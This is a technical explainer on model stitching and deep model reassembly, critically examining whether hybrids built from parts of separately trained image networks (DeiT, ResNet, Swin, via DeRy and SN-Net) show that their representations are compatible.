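# Stitchable Networks and Model Reassembly as Evidence That Trained Networks Are Compatible

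## What it means to join parts of trained networks

Model stitching builds a neural network from pieces of trained networks. An engineer cuts one network partway through, keeps the front, and attaches it to the back of another network, with a small adapter in between that converts the first piece's output into input for the second. Researchers began doing this in 2014 to test whether two networks had learned the same things. Since 2022 several groups have used it to make usable models, mostly in sizes that nobody had trained. Many of these hybrids work well, but whether that shows that separately trained networks are compatible depends on which networks the engineers joined and how much retraining they did afterward.

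In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) named two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces a network with its own internal representations, which no other network can use. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, so a part from one should work in another.

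### Why the features do not line up

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights (the numbers that training adjusts), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. These intermediate lists are the network's activations, and the length of the list a layer passes on is that layer's width. A block is one or more consecutive layers that an engineer treats as a unit to cut out and reuse.

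In a transformer, the natural block is an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the input, followed by a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. DeiT, a family of image classifiers that Touvron, Cord and colleagues introduced in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), stacks twelve such blocks. Each model cuts a picture into 196 square patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds one extra vector for the final classification, and passes all 197 through the blocks. Each vector has 192 numbers in DeiT-Ti, the smallest model, 384 in DeiT-S, and 768 in DeiT-B.

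Nothing in the design determines what the 57th of those numbers should represent. The simplest case is a layer with N hidden units whose output is a sum of N terms, a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where w_j and b_j are the weights and bias coming into unit j, a_j holds the weights going out, and σ is the nonlinear function. If units 5 and 57 swap places along with their weights and biases, the sum has the same terms in a different order, so the network computes the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this permutation symmetry and a symmetry of scale. For functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the output. Each feed-forward layer of DeiT-Ti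 has 768 hidden units, and the number of possible orders has more than 1,800 digits. Since training begins from random weights, nothing leads two runs to the same order.

Transformers have a further freedom because all their blocks read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. An orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) can turn the axes of that vector's space so that each new coordinate is a blend of the old ones. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two independently trained transformers by estimating one such transformation for the residual stream, a reordering of the units in every feed-forward layer, and a looser kind of reordering for the attention heads. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of one design, trained from different random seeds, compute the same function up to a rotation.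 This hypothesis is drawn from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m. There is older evidence that at least some of the disagreement between networks is only in how their units are ordered. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one image classifier to match another's, and could then blend the two sets of weights in any proportion without increasing the error.

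In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) connected the front of one image network directly to the back of another without correcting for the mismatch. The hybrid misclassified more than 99% of test images, compared with 43% for the intact network.

### The stitched network

The remedy is to train a small map at the join. Call the network that supplies the front part the source and the one that supplies the back part the target. Let H be the source's layers up to the cut, T the target's layers after its own cut, and S the map between them, the stitching layer. The stitched network is then

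F = T ∘ S ∘ H,

or, for an input x, F(x) = T(S(H(x))). The input passes through the source's front, then the stitching layer, then the target's back. The two cuts need not fall at the same depth.

Suppose the first six blocks of DeiT-Ti, the source, feed into the last six blocks of DeiT-S, the target. The DeiT-Ti blocks output vectors of 192 numbers, and the DeiT-S blocks take vectors of 384. The stitching layer between them is a 192 × 384 matrix plus 384 biases, or 74,112 trainable numbers, and the same matrix acts on each of the 197 vectors. By comparison, a DeiT-Ti block has about 445,000 weights and a DeiT-S block about 1.8 million. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) reports 14.0 million for the whole hybrid, so the stitching layer is about 0.5% of the total.

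A matrix is a sensible choice because it can undo a reordering, a rescaling or a rotation, which are the differences that carry no meaning. It can also stretch some directions, drop others and blend features together, but it cannot compute a nonlinear feature that the source lacks. Bansal and colleagues insist on this limit because a sufficiently powerful stitching layer could learn to turn any representation into any other, and we could then learn nothing about the two networks from the hybrid's success.

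### A test of compatibility

Stitching began as a diagnostic. Lenc and Vedaldi froze the weights of both networks and trained only the stitching layer. If the resulting "Franken-CNN" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network) classified as well as the original, they took the two representations to be equivalent. Bansal and colleagues measured the drop in performance as a stitching penalty, which is the lowest loss that any permitted stitching layer can achieve minus the loss of the intact target. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and joined each pair at one depth after another. At every depth, the hybrids' error stayed within about three percentage points of the originals'. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also matched networks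 of the same design with a single matrix and biases. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the front of an untrained, random network onto a trained back. The penalty was high at deep joins but low at the earliest ones, so a successful join near the input is weak evidence of compatibility. Researchers still use the frozen test, for instance on large vision models in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and on language models from different architecture families in *NinaXander* (2026). However, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, doubt that a good score always means matching representations.

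Training a stitching layer for every pair of depths takes time, and there is a cheaper comparison that needs no hybrid at all. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. One shows the same n images to both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. Within each network separately, one then works out how similar every image's activations are to every other image's, which gives a table of n by n numbers, and CKA is a score of how well the two tables agree. The widths of the layers do not matter, because both tables have n rows and n columns. If X and Y hold the recorded activations, one row per image and with each column's average subtracted, the linear version is

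CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering the features, rotating them or multiplying them all by one constant leaves it unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues checked it on ten networks of the same design with different random starts, asking for each layer which layer of another network resembled it most. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression, the best of the older methods they tried, 45.4%.

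CKA and stitching can disagree badly, though. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not later layers use them. Adding a thousand random features to a layer would lower its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer could discard them. Bansal and colleagues found a similar disagreement when they compared a network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images with one trained by SimCLR, which needs no labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. CKA also gives the same score in both directions, while the result of stitching can depend on which network supplies the front. The front of a good network may improve a poor one, even when the front of the poor network would harm the good one.

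### The engineer's aim

People who stitch networks to use them want a good model that runs within a chosen amount of computation, and they will accept any training that helps. The usual measure of computation is FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations that one input requires. DeiT-Ti needs 1.3 billion per image, DeiT-S 4.6 billion and DeiT-B 17.6 billion, so a device limited to ten billion has to use DeiT-S and leave more than half of that limit unused. Pan and colleagues give the example of a mobile app that has to run on tens of thousands of different Android devices. The limit can also change on a single device, as *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) points out, when the workload changes or the user prefers a quick answer to a good one.

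*Elastic Selective Spectral Hybrids for Train-Once, Export-Many Budgeted Inference* (2026) starts from the observation that training a separate model for every budget is expensive. One solution is to nest small models inside a large one and train them together. *Star Elastic* (2026) fits language models of 12, 23 and 30 billion parameters into one file of 58.9 gigabytes, where three separate files would take 126.1. Stitching instead tries to make the missing sizes from models that already exist. The hybrid of six DeiT-Ti and six DeiT-S blocks uses 2.9 billion FLOPs, about midway between the two original models. Pan and colleagues' system, SN-Net, makes many such hybrids from one model family, while an earlier system, DeRy, builds a single network for a given budget from a mixed collection of models.

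There is little reason to keep the old weights fixed for this purpose. By default, SN-Net uses full tuning, which means that training after the join adjusts all the hybrid's weights, including those inside the borrowed blocks. In the worked example, training can change about 14 million numbers with full tuning, compared with 74,112 with frozen stitching.

Bansal and colleagues froze the front layers of an untrained ResNet-164, an image network, and trained all the layers behind them from scratch. They report that a test of this kind can fail to distinguish trained front layers from random ones, because the retrained layers have enough freedom to adapt to whatever input they receive. So when a fully tuned hybrid does well, we can safely infer only that the borrowed blocks were not a major obstacle. Showing that they helped requires at least a comparison with the same architecture trained from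 random weights for the same time. Even a clear advantage over that network would show only that trained blocks are a good starting point, not that they were compatible before tuning.

Frozen stitching supports a stronger claim when it works, provided that a random source fails at the same join. Its failures are harder to interpret because the source may have discarded information the target needs, or may have kept it in a form that no single matrix can convert. Some intermediate designs keep the blocks frozen but train the final classifier along with the stitching layer.

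### What separately trained networks still share

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if they trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits their purpose of tracing where published models came from, but it is too loose a standard for evidence of compatibility, because networks that meet it may still have a lot in common.

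The most obvious influence on whether two networks can be joined is their training data. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments, similar training data mattered more when the networks were joined at a deeper layer. They joined the later layers of AlexNet, an image network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), to the early layers of three other networks. One was trained on ImageNet, one on Places (photographs of scenes) and one on a mixture of the two. When the join came after the first convolutional layer, all three hybrids matched the intact AlexNet's 43% error. When it came after the fifth, the error was 50% with the ImageNet network, 52% with the mixture and 65% with the Places network.

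Shared labels seem to matter less. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects, and the first half of its layers worked in a ten-class network about as well as that network's own first half. Layers from networks trained on ImageNet without labels also joined well to a supervised network at every depth. But the early layers of a network trained on entirely random labels were not good substitutes.

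Networks may also share a design. The three DeiT models all have twelve blocks and use 64 numbers per attention head, and differ only in width and number of heads. Networks may also share a teacher, which is harder to see. In distillation, a network is trained to reproduce the outputs of another. Touvron and colleagues' default teacher for the distilled DeiT models was RegNetY-16GF, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Two students of that teacher have separate random starts, but both are trained to reproduce its outputs.

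Networks are most closely related when they share an ancestor. Two models may be fine-tuned versions of one original, or a small model may be made by pruning a large one and keeping some of its layers. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers of the language model Llama 3.1-8B were used for each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.2-1B. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the numbering of the features largely unchanged. Llemma began as Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), yet Zhu and colleagues could still detect the relationship by matching units one to one. Joining such closely related networks is therefore a weak test of whether unrelated networks agree.

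Engineers have no reason to avoid such ties and some reason to seek them out. SN-Net makes its hybrids from complete pretrained models called anchors. Pan and colleagues recommend that all anchors come from the same pretraining domain, because it would otherwise be hard for a stitching layer to convert one anchor's activations into another's.

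## Deep model reassembly: one network from a mixed collection

Pan and colleagues wanted similar anchors, whereas *Deep Model Reassembly* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used trained image classifiers available online, which differed in design, training data and training method. Its system, DeRy, combines parts of these classifiers into one network that fits given resource limits. A mixed collection is a harder test of compatibility than one model family, because shared design or data can explain less of any success.

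### The task and the collection

A user gives DeRy a task, a limit on parameters and a limit on FLOPs. If M is the assembled network, P_T(M) its performance on task T, |M| its size and C the limit, the aim is to

maximize P_T(M) subject to |M| ≤ C,

where every layer of M comes from some model in the collection. The stitching layer at each join is a 1×1 convolution. This applies one matrix at every position of the image grid, so it can do no more than the matrix in the DeiT example.

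Simpler ways to use a collection of models have drawbacks. Picking the best model for the task relies on unreliable predictive scores, running several models together takes several times the computation, and averaging their weights requires similar designs. Yang and colleagues also had a pilot result in favor of reassembly. It used ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose layers form four stages, each working on a coarser grid than the one before. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 84.67% accuracy, and one pretrained on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs, reached 82.57%. A hybrid with the first two stages of the iNaturalist network and the last two of the ImageNet network reached 85.30%.

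"Deep Model Reassembly" also joined the front half of ResNet-50 to the back half of Swin-T, a small transformer that applies attention within windows of the image. This hybrid reached 85.77% accuracy, compared with 85.56% for the intact Swin-T, which has slightly fewer parameters. Training could change all the weights in these trials, so the small gains show only that the joins did no lasting harm.

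The full collection had 21 architectures and 30 sets of weights. It included convolutional networks (ResNet, ResNeXt, RegNetY and MobileNetV3) and transformers (ViT and Swin). Some were trained with labels, and others with methods that don't need them, such as SimCLR and MAE. The training data included ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21K, iNaturalist and chest X-rays.

### Cutting the networks into blocks

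DeRy first cuts every network into four blocks and sorts the blocks into four groups, which Yang and colleagues call equivalence sets. In the strict sense, two blocks are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. That definition is no use here, since blocks from different networks may not even accept inputs of the same width. Yang and colleagues replace it with a score they call functional similarity:

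S(B, B′) = s(B(X), B′(X′)) + s(X, X′).

Here X is the set of activations that enter block B in its own network, and X′ is the set that enters block B′ in the other network when both process the same images. The similarity measure s is linear CKA, so the score runs from 0 to 2. It is high when the two networks arrange the images similarly both before and after the blocks. Yang and colleagues computed it on one twentieth of the training images.

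The word "functional" overstates what this score measures. B never receives activations from the other network, so the score compares representations at two points in each network but doesn't measure what B would do with the other network's features. Yang and colleagues note that the condition is necessary but not sufficient for two networks to be identical.

A network of 16 layers can be cut into four consecutive blocks in 455 ways, and DeRy has to choose the cuts for all 30 networks together. It starts from random cuts and improves them step by step. For each cut, it compares leaving it in place, moving it one layer earlier, and moving it one layer later, then keeps whichever gives the highest total similarity. No block may take up more than 30% of its network.

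These moves alternate with clustering. DeRy assigns each of the 120 blocks to one of the four sets by its similarity to that set's cluster centre. The block with the highest total similarity to the rest of its set then becomes the new centre. This procedure can settle on a poor solution, so Yang and colleagues ran it from 200 random starts and kept the best result.

The sets mostly grouped blocks of similar depth. For example, the bottom blocks of all the networks were in the same set, and Yang and colleagues conclude that networks learn similar patterns at similar stages. That may well be true, but the formula makes this grouping more likely for the first blocks. They all receive the same images, so their s(X, X′) term is at or near its maximum whatever the networks have learned.

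### Choosing one block from each set

DeRy assembles a network from one block in each set and one at each of the four positions in depth, so every block keeps its original place in the order. If the sets matched the depth positions exactly, there would be 30⁴ = 810,000 combinations. Yang and colleagues wrote the choice as an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no decisions, but in practice they drew 500 random candidates for each budget and ranked them.

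The ranking uses NASWOT, short for "neural architecture search without training", a score that researchers had used to compare network designs without training any of them. DeRy passes a batch of 32 pictures through a candidate and turns each picture's features into a string of bits according to their signs. It then fills a 32 × 32 table K, whose entries are larger the more two pictures' strings agree, and computes log(det K). For just two pictures whose strings of N bits agree in m places, the usual form of the table has N on the diagonal and m elsewhere, so

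det K = N² − m².

If the two strings are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The score rises as the strings become more different. The reasoning is that a network will struggle to learn to tell pictures apart if it gives them nearly the same string. DeRy averages the score over five batches.

NASWOT uses no labels, and the stitching layers are still untrained at this point. In principle, a candidate could spread the pictures well apart even if its blocks did not fit together. Yang and colleagues checked that the score correlated with accuracy for ten pretrained models on eight tasks, and for a public library of models on ImageNet. All of these were complete networks, so the check gives little evidence of how well the score ranks hybrids.

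### Swapping blocks into ResNet-50

The paper tests compatibility most directly in a smaller experiment. Yang and colleagues replaced the third and fourth stages of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a block from ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 or RegNetY-8G, using a single stitching layer. They kept the borrowed weights frozen and trained the stitching layer and the final classifier for 20 epochs, or passes through the training images. When the new block came from the matching stage of its own network, the hybrid classified at least 70% of test images correctly. A ResNet-50 they trained from scratch for 100 epochs reached 76.8%, so these hybrids were at most about seven percentage points less accurate.

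This is good evidence that separately trained networks can use each other's features after a linear correction. However, the four networks were fairly similar, since all are convolutional, have four stages and were trained on ImageNet.

Blocks from other stages did much worse. This may be partly because each later stage of ResNet-50 halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the number of features at each position. A block in the wrong place can therefore receive a grid size and features it was not trained on, and a 1×1 convolution can do little to correct for both. *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching* reports good performance even when very low layers feed very high ones. But that work resizes the grid by interpolation and uses nonlinear adapters, so its success is weaker evidence that the two networks were compatible.

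Functional similarity put the blocks from any one network in the right order of accuracy, although accuracy did not rise in proportion to it.

### Frozen and fully tuned accuracy

For the main ImageNet results, Yang and colleagues trained two versions of each assembled network for 100 epochs each. One used frozen stitching, in which the final classifier was also trainable, and the other used full tuning. The last column of the table is the frozen accuracy divided by the fully tuned accuracy.

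| Limit on parameters / FLOPs | Parameters trained in frozen version | Frozen accuracy | Fully tuned accuracy | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million / 3 billion | 1.02 of 7.83 million | 41.2% | 76.9% | 54% |
| 30 million / 6 billion | 1.57 of 24.89 million | 60.5% | 79.6% | 76% |
| 50 million / 10 billion | 3.92 of 40.41 million | 72.0% | 81.3% | 89% |
| 90 million / 20 billion | 1.27 of 80.66 million | 78.6% | 82.4% | 95% |

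Yang and colleagues take the 78.6% result as a convincing sign that differently trained models are "largely graftable". That is a fair description of the largest model, which barely needed its blocks retrained. But the same procedure, applied to the same collection, also produced models that depend heavily on retraining. The smallest loses 35.7 points when its blocks are frozen, which leaves it close to useless, and the next smallest loses 19.1.

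Differences in the number of trained parameters do not explain this. In the largest model, 1.6% of the parameters were trained, compared with 13% in the smallest. Larger blocks may keep more information that a stitching layer can use, but the four models also contain different blocks, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of which networks DeRy joined.

The paper's abstract describes the 78.6% as accuracy "without fine-tuning", which is correct if fine-tuning means changing the inherited weights. But the blocks did not work together as downloaded. The stitching layers and the classifier had 100 epochs of supervised training on ImageNet, or about 128 million presentations of a labelled image.

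The best model joins four blocks with three stitching layers, and Yang and colleagues describe it as a hybrid of a convolutional network and Swin. Of the blocks in their diagram, one combination closely matches the parameter count: the first stage of ResNeXt-50, then two pieces of Swin-Small, then the later layers of Swin-Base. Swin-Base ends in 1,024 features, so a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 1,025,000 weights and biases. That would leave only about 245,000 of the 1.27 million trained parameters for the stitching layers.

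If this reading is right, very small corrections were enough, but the joins were also easy. Only the join from ResNeXt-50 to Swin-Small crosses between different kinds of architecture, and it comes after the first stage. Bansal and colleagues found that even a front with random weights does little damage that close to the input. The next join connects two pieces of Swin-Small, and the last connects Swin-Small to Swin-Base, a wider model of the same family. The Swin-Base piece alone would hold about 49 million of the 80.66 million parameters, so the best result from the mixed collection would mostly be a result about Swin. The hybrid is still more than four points below the intact Swin-Small (82.8%) and Swin-Base (83.1%).

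The chosen blocks also had less varied training data than the collection as a whole. The diagram of the assembled ImageNet models lists four kinds of pretraining, all of which include ImageNet. Two add a far larger image set, either JFT-300M or IG-1B-Targeted. None of the collection's X-ray or iNaturalist networks appears in the diagram.

A later system, PA-DNN, seems at first to do much better with frozen blocks. *Differentiable Neural Network for Assembling Blocks* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes how it learns where to cut the networks and which blocks to pick for a given dataset. Over four runs on CIFAR-100, its hybrids averaged 81.06% accuracy when only the stitching layers were trainable and 83.18% with full training. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 94.83% and 96.66%. Hybrids with frozen blocks therefore reached 97% to 98% of the accuracy of fully trained ones.

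But PA-DNN's stitching layers are much larger than DeRy's. They use 3×3 convolutions, which also combine neighboring positions in the grid, and they made up 22% to 50% of the hybrid's parameters in the CIFAR-100 runs. Freezing the rest is a weak restriction when up to half the parameters are being trained. The collection also included a ResNet-50 already trained on CIFAR-10 and another trained on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues present their system as an improvement on DeRy because, they write, DeRy needs full training to adapt to a new task. That is a reasonable summary for DeRy's smaller models, but the largest one did quite well without full training.

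### What the equivalence sets add

Yang and colleagues also tested how much each stage of their method contributes. All the results are for the budget of 50 million parameters and 10 billion FLOPs, with frozen blocks and 100 epochs of training.

| How DeRy cuts the networks | Candidates ranked by NASWOT | 25 candidates trained in full |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence sets | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Random cuts | 70.5% | 72.2% |

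The equivalence sets add 1.5 points when the choice is made using NASWOT and 1.3 points when it is made by training. This is a modest gain for the part of the system meant to identify interchangeable blocks, and it may not come from better cuts. In the random condition, Yang and colleagues also dropped the rule that blocks keep their original order, which could explain some or all of the difference. A fairer control would cut the networks at random but still put front blocks at the front.

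Discarding block order made a difference of only a point or two, which is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 experiment, where putting a block in the wrong position did serious damage. The most likely explanation is that the table reports the candidates that the search selected. A search can find a tolerable arrangement even if most are bad, so the typical candidate could differ much more between the two conditions than the selected one does.

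Each accuracy in the table is a single figure with no estimate of spread, and Yang and colleagues warn on their code page that partitioning and reassembly can give different results from run to run. In PA-DNN, a different system, the four CIFAR-100 runs with frozen blocks ranged from 79.39% to 82.73%. If DeRy's search varies even half as much, a 1.5-point gain in one comparison could be due to chance.

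NASWOT makes the search much faster. With the equivalence sets, training 25 candidates took 135 GPU-days, while ranking with NASWOT took 0.23. Yang and colleagues report a 10,000-fold saving, which is right per candidate (about 5.4 GPU-days against 0.0005), but the saving for the whole search was only about 590-fold. Selecting networks by training them gave better results, despite testing far fewer candidates. Even with random cuts, this approach slightly beat the complete DeRy method (72.2% against 72.0%). An engineer with little compute would sensibly accept that loss, but it adds to the doubt about whether NASWOT detects which blocks fit together.

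### What the pretrained weights add

DeRy chooses a new architecture and supplies it with trained weights, so a fully tuned hybrid could succeed because of either one. As a minimum test of whether the inherited weights help, Yang and colleagues also trained the assembled architectures from random weights. They report a substantial drop in accuracy and conclude that both the architecture and the inherited weights contribute.

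The hybrids' advantage over networks trained from scratch depended on the length of training. After 100 epochs of full tuning, the hybrid with 24.89 million parameters reached 79.6% accuracy, against 78.3% for a Swin-T trained from scratch for as long, and the 40.41-million-parameter hybrid reached 81.2%, against 80.8% for Swin-Small. After 300 epochs, the standard length, the smaller hybrid tied with Swin-T at 81.2%, and the larger one fell behind Swin-Small, 82.3% to 82.8%. The 80.66-million-parameter hybrid was barely ahead of Swin-Base, 83.2% to 83.1%. The 7.83-million-parameter hybrid had a clearer lead over the best small model, RegNetY-800M, 78.4% to 76.3%, but it needs almost four times as many FLOPs. These comparisons use different architectures, so they do not isolate the value of the inherited weights, but they suggest that the weights mostly save training time. They also leave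 out the compute used to train the original models that supplied those weights.

Full tuning also seems to make the number of joins unimportant. Yang and colleagues cut the networks into four, five or six blocks and fully tuned the resulting hybrids for 100 epochs under the 30-million-parameter limit. Accuracy was 79.6%, 79.7% and 79.8%, respectively. If each join did lasting damage, the six-block hybrid, with five joins, should have been the least accurate. Either the additional joins were harmless from the start or tuning repaired the damage. Results for frozen versions of the same hybrids could have shown which explanation is right, but the paper reports only the tuned ones.

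The last set of experiments compares hybrids with intact pretrained networks as starting points for other tasks. Yang and colleagues fully tuned both on nine image datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, birds and textures. The hybrids generally beat networks of similar size trained from scratch, but they beat the pretrained networks only on cars, aircraft and flowers. When Yang and colleagues first trained the parts of each hybrid together on ImageNet for another 100 epochs, the hybrids became better starting points than the best model in the collection.

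## Stitchable neural networks: many sizes from one model family

DeRy has to search again for every new budget. SN-Net instead produces a single large network that contains dozens of smaller ones, and a device can switch between them at runtime.

Pan and colleagues took the earlier stitching experiments to imply that models of one family, pretrained on the same task, are compatible enough to be joined. They built their system on this assumption. The best evidence on whether the assumption was right comes from their ablations, in which they remove or change one part of the system at a time.

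### From three models to 71

The main example uses DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B, all trained on ImageNet. SN-Net keeps the three models whole and adds stitching layers between them, which are 1×1 convolutions as in DeRy. A hybrid starts in a smaller model, crosses one stitching layer and ends at a larger model's classifier.

Every join runs from a smaller network to the next larger one. DeiT-Ti can feed DeiT-S, and DeiT-S can feed DeiT-B, but DeiT-Ti cannot feed DeiT-B. Pan and colleagues call this limit to neighboring sizes nearest stitching, and they adopt it because training may have led anchors of very different sizes to very different solutions.

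SN-Net also limits how far apart in depth the two cuts can be. Kornblith and colleagues had found that neighboring layers have similar representations, so SN-Net groups block positions into sliding windows. Each window covers two consecutive positions and starts one position after the previous window, which gives eleven windows for twelve blocks. Within a window, each model can be cut after either block, and all the joins share one stitching layer. A hybrid that takes its first six blocks from DeiT-Ti can therefore take the last five, six or seven from DeiT-S.

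Each pair of anchors can be cut at the same depth in 12 ways and one position apart in 22 ways, which gives 34 hybrids. Two pairs give 68 hybrids, and the three intact anchors bring the total to 71 networks. The stitching layers add little to the size. The eleven matrices between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S and the eleven between DeiT-S and DeiT-B have about 4.1 million parameters in total, compared with 114.4 million in the anchors.

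When models in a family differ in depth, as in Swin, SN-Net matches each block of the shallower model to more than one block of the deeper model. It joins blocks only within the same stage so that the grid sizes agree.

### Calculating the first matrix

A new layer normally starts with random weights. SN-Net instead calculates a starting matrix for each stitching layer from about 100 training images, which it passes through both anchors. Let A hold the source's activations at its cut and B the target's activations at its own cut, with one row for each vector. In the join from DeiT-Ti to DeiT-S, 100 images with 197 vectors each give 19,700 rows. A then has 192 columns and B has 384. The aim is to find the matrix M that minimizes

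‖AM − B‖.

This is ordinary linear regression, in which a weighted sum of the 192 source features has to predict each of the 384 target features. The solution is

M = A⁺B,

where A⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse of A. If no source feature is a linear combination of the others, A⁺ equals (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ, the usual regression formula. The calculation takes a few seconds on a CPU and uses no labels. In further tests, Pan, Cai and Zhuang, in *Supplementary Material for Stitchable Neural Networks*, compared starts from 50, 100 and 200 images. All three led to better hybrids than a random start, and using more images brought no further gain.

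### Training all the networks together

SN-Net then trains all 71 networks together. Each step draws one network at random, passes a batch of 1,024 images through it, and updates every weight that network uses. The next step may draw a different network that shares many of those weights. Training uses both the labels and distillation from RegNetY-160, another name for the RegNetY-16GF used as the teacher for the distilled DeiT models.

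Training lasted 50 epochs and took about 110 GPU-hours. Each of the 71 networks got about 880 training steps, or 70% of a single pass through ImageNet. This was enough only because the networks share many of their blocks. The first block of DeiT-Ti, for example, is part of 35 of the 71 networks.

Pan and colleagues calculate the saving by assuming that all 71 networks would otherwise be trained from scratch for 300 epochs each, or 21,300 epochs in total. SN-Net needs 300 epochs for each of its three anchors and 50 for the joint training. That adds up to 950 epochs, about 22 times fewer. Storage falls by a similar factor, from 2,630 million parameters to 118 million.

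Few engineers would want all 71 sizes, though. Training four networks separately would take 1,200 epochs, and SN-Net would save someone who needed only those four about a fifth of that. The calculation does understate the saving in one way, because it includes the epochs spent training anchors that anyone can download. Starting from downloaded anchors, an engineer can get a missing size with 50 epochs of training instead of 300, and the same 50 epochs also produce the other sizes.

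### Accuracy at different sizes

The table compares hybrids inside SN-Net with networks of the same architecture that Pan and colleagues trained separately from random weights. It also includes the three anchors.

| Blocks from DeiT-Ti / S / B | FLOPs (billions) | Trained separately, 300 epochs | Inside SN-Net, 50 joint epochs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | 1.3 | 72.1% | 70.6% | −1.5 |
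| 9 / 3 / 0 | 2.1 | 75.9% | 72.6% | −3.3 |
| 6 / 6 / 0 | 2.9 | 78.2% | 76.5% | −1.7 |
| 3 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 79.4% | 78.2% | −1.2 |
| 0 / 12 / 0 | 4.6 | 79.8% | 79.5% | −0.3 |
| 0 / 9 / 3 | 7.9 | 79.4% | 80.0% | +0.6 |
| 0 / 6 / 6 | 11.2 | failed | 81.5% | n/a |
| 0 / 3 / 9 | 14.3 | 80.3% | 82.0% | +1.7 |
| 0 / 0 / 12 | 17.6 | 81.8% | 81.9% | +0.1 |

In SN-Net, accuracy rises with almost every increase in size. The hybrids of DeiT-S and DeiT-B also beat their separately trained counterparts, one of which could not be trained because its loss became NaN (not a number).

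These counterparts are weak baselines, however. The separately trained network with nine DeiT-S blocks and three DeiT-B blocks is less accurate than plain DeiT-S, although it needs about 70% more computation. Networks that double in width partway through seem to train badly from scratch with DeiT's settings, and using pretrained blocks avoids this. Some of SN-Net's 1.7-point lead could also come from its teacher, RegNetY-160, if the separately trained hybrids had no teacher. The separately trained anchors are within a tenth of a point of the accuracies that Touvron and colleagues reported for DeiT without distillation, which suggests that the anchors, at least, had none.

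The hybrids of DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S all do worse than separately trained networks. The one with nine DeiT-Ti blocks is only half a point more accurate than the original DeiT-Ti, yet uses about 60% more computation. Pan and colleagues suggest that the larger performance gap between these two anchors may be the reason, and that training from scratch can find a better solution in this case.

DeiT-Ti itself loses 1.5 points, so joint training damaged one of the models it started from. The likely cause is how SN-Net samples networks during training. It draws the complete DeiT-Ti only once in 71 steps on average, but it draws a hybrid that begins with DeiT-Ti blocks and ends with DeiT-S blocks 34 times as often. Those steps adjust DeiT-Ti's early blocks to suit the later blocks of DeiT-S. Training updates DeiT-Ti's own classifier only when it draws the whole model.

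The supplementary material supports this explanation. In one test, every step trained three networks, a hybrid and both of its anchors, with the larger anchor as teacher. This mainly improved DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, while most hybrids did no better than under the usual method. Pan and colleagues report no significant interference among the hybrids, which may be true, but there was evidently some between the hybrids and the smallest anchor.

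### Other model families

The same method produced a similar range of models from Swin-Ti, Swin-S and Swin-B. Pan and colleagues used versions pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a larger dataset, because the ordinary ImageNet versions of Swin-S and Swin-B are too close in accuracy (83.1% and 83.5%) for intermediate sizes to be of much use. They also joined two fast image transformers, LeViT-192 and LeViT-256. One hybrid reached 80.7% accuracy with 977 million FLOPs, close to BigNASModel-XL's 80.9% with 1,040 million. BigNASModel-XL comes from a system that trains many sizes from scratch.

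Two further experiments used ResNet-18 as the source and either ResNet-50 or Swin-Ti as the target. After 30 epochs, the hybrids filled the gap between the anchors reasonably well, although the models are shallow and so allowed few hybrids. The Swin-Ti experiment is more relevant to compatibility because it joins a convolutional network to a transformer. A single matrix can connect them because both models reduce the image grid in the same four steps. But training could again change the blocks on both sides, so the experiment adds little to the similar hybrid of ResNet-50 and Swin-T that Yang and colleagues had already tuned.

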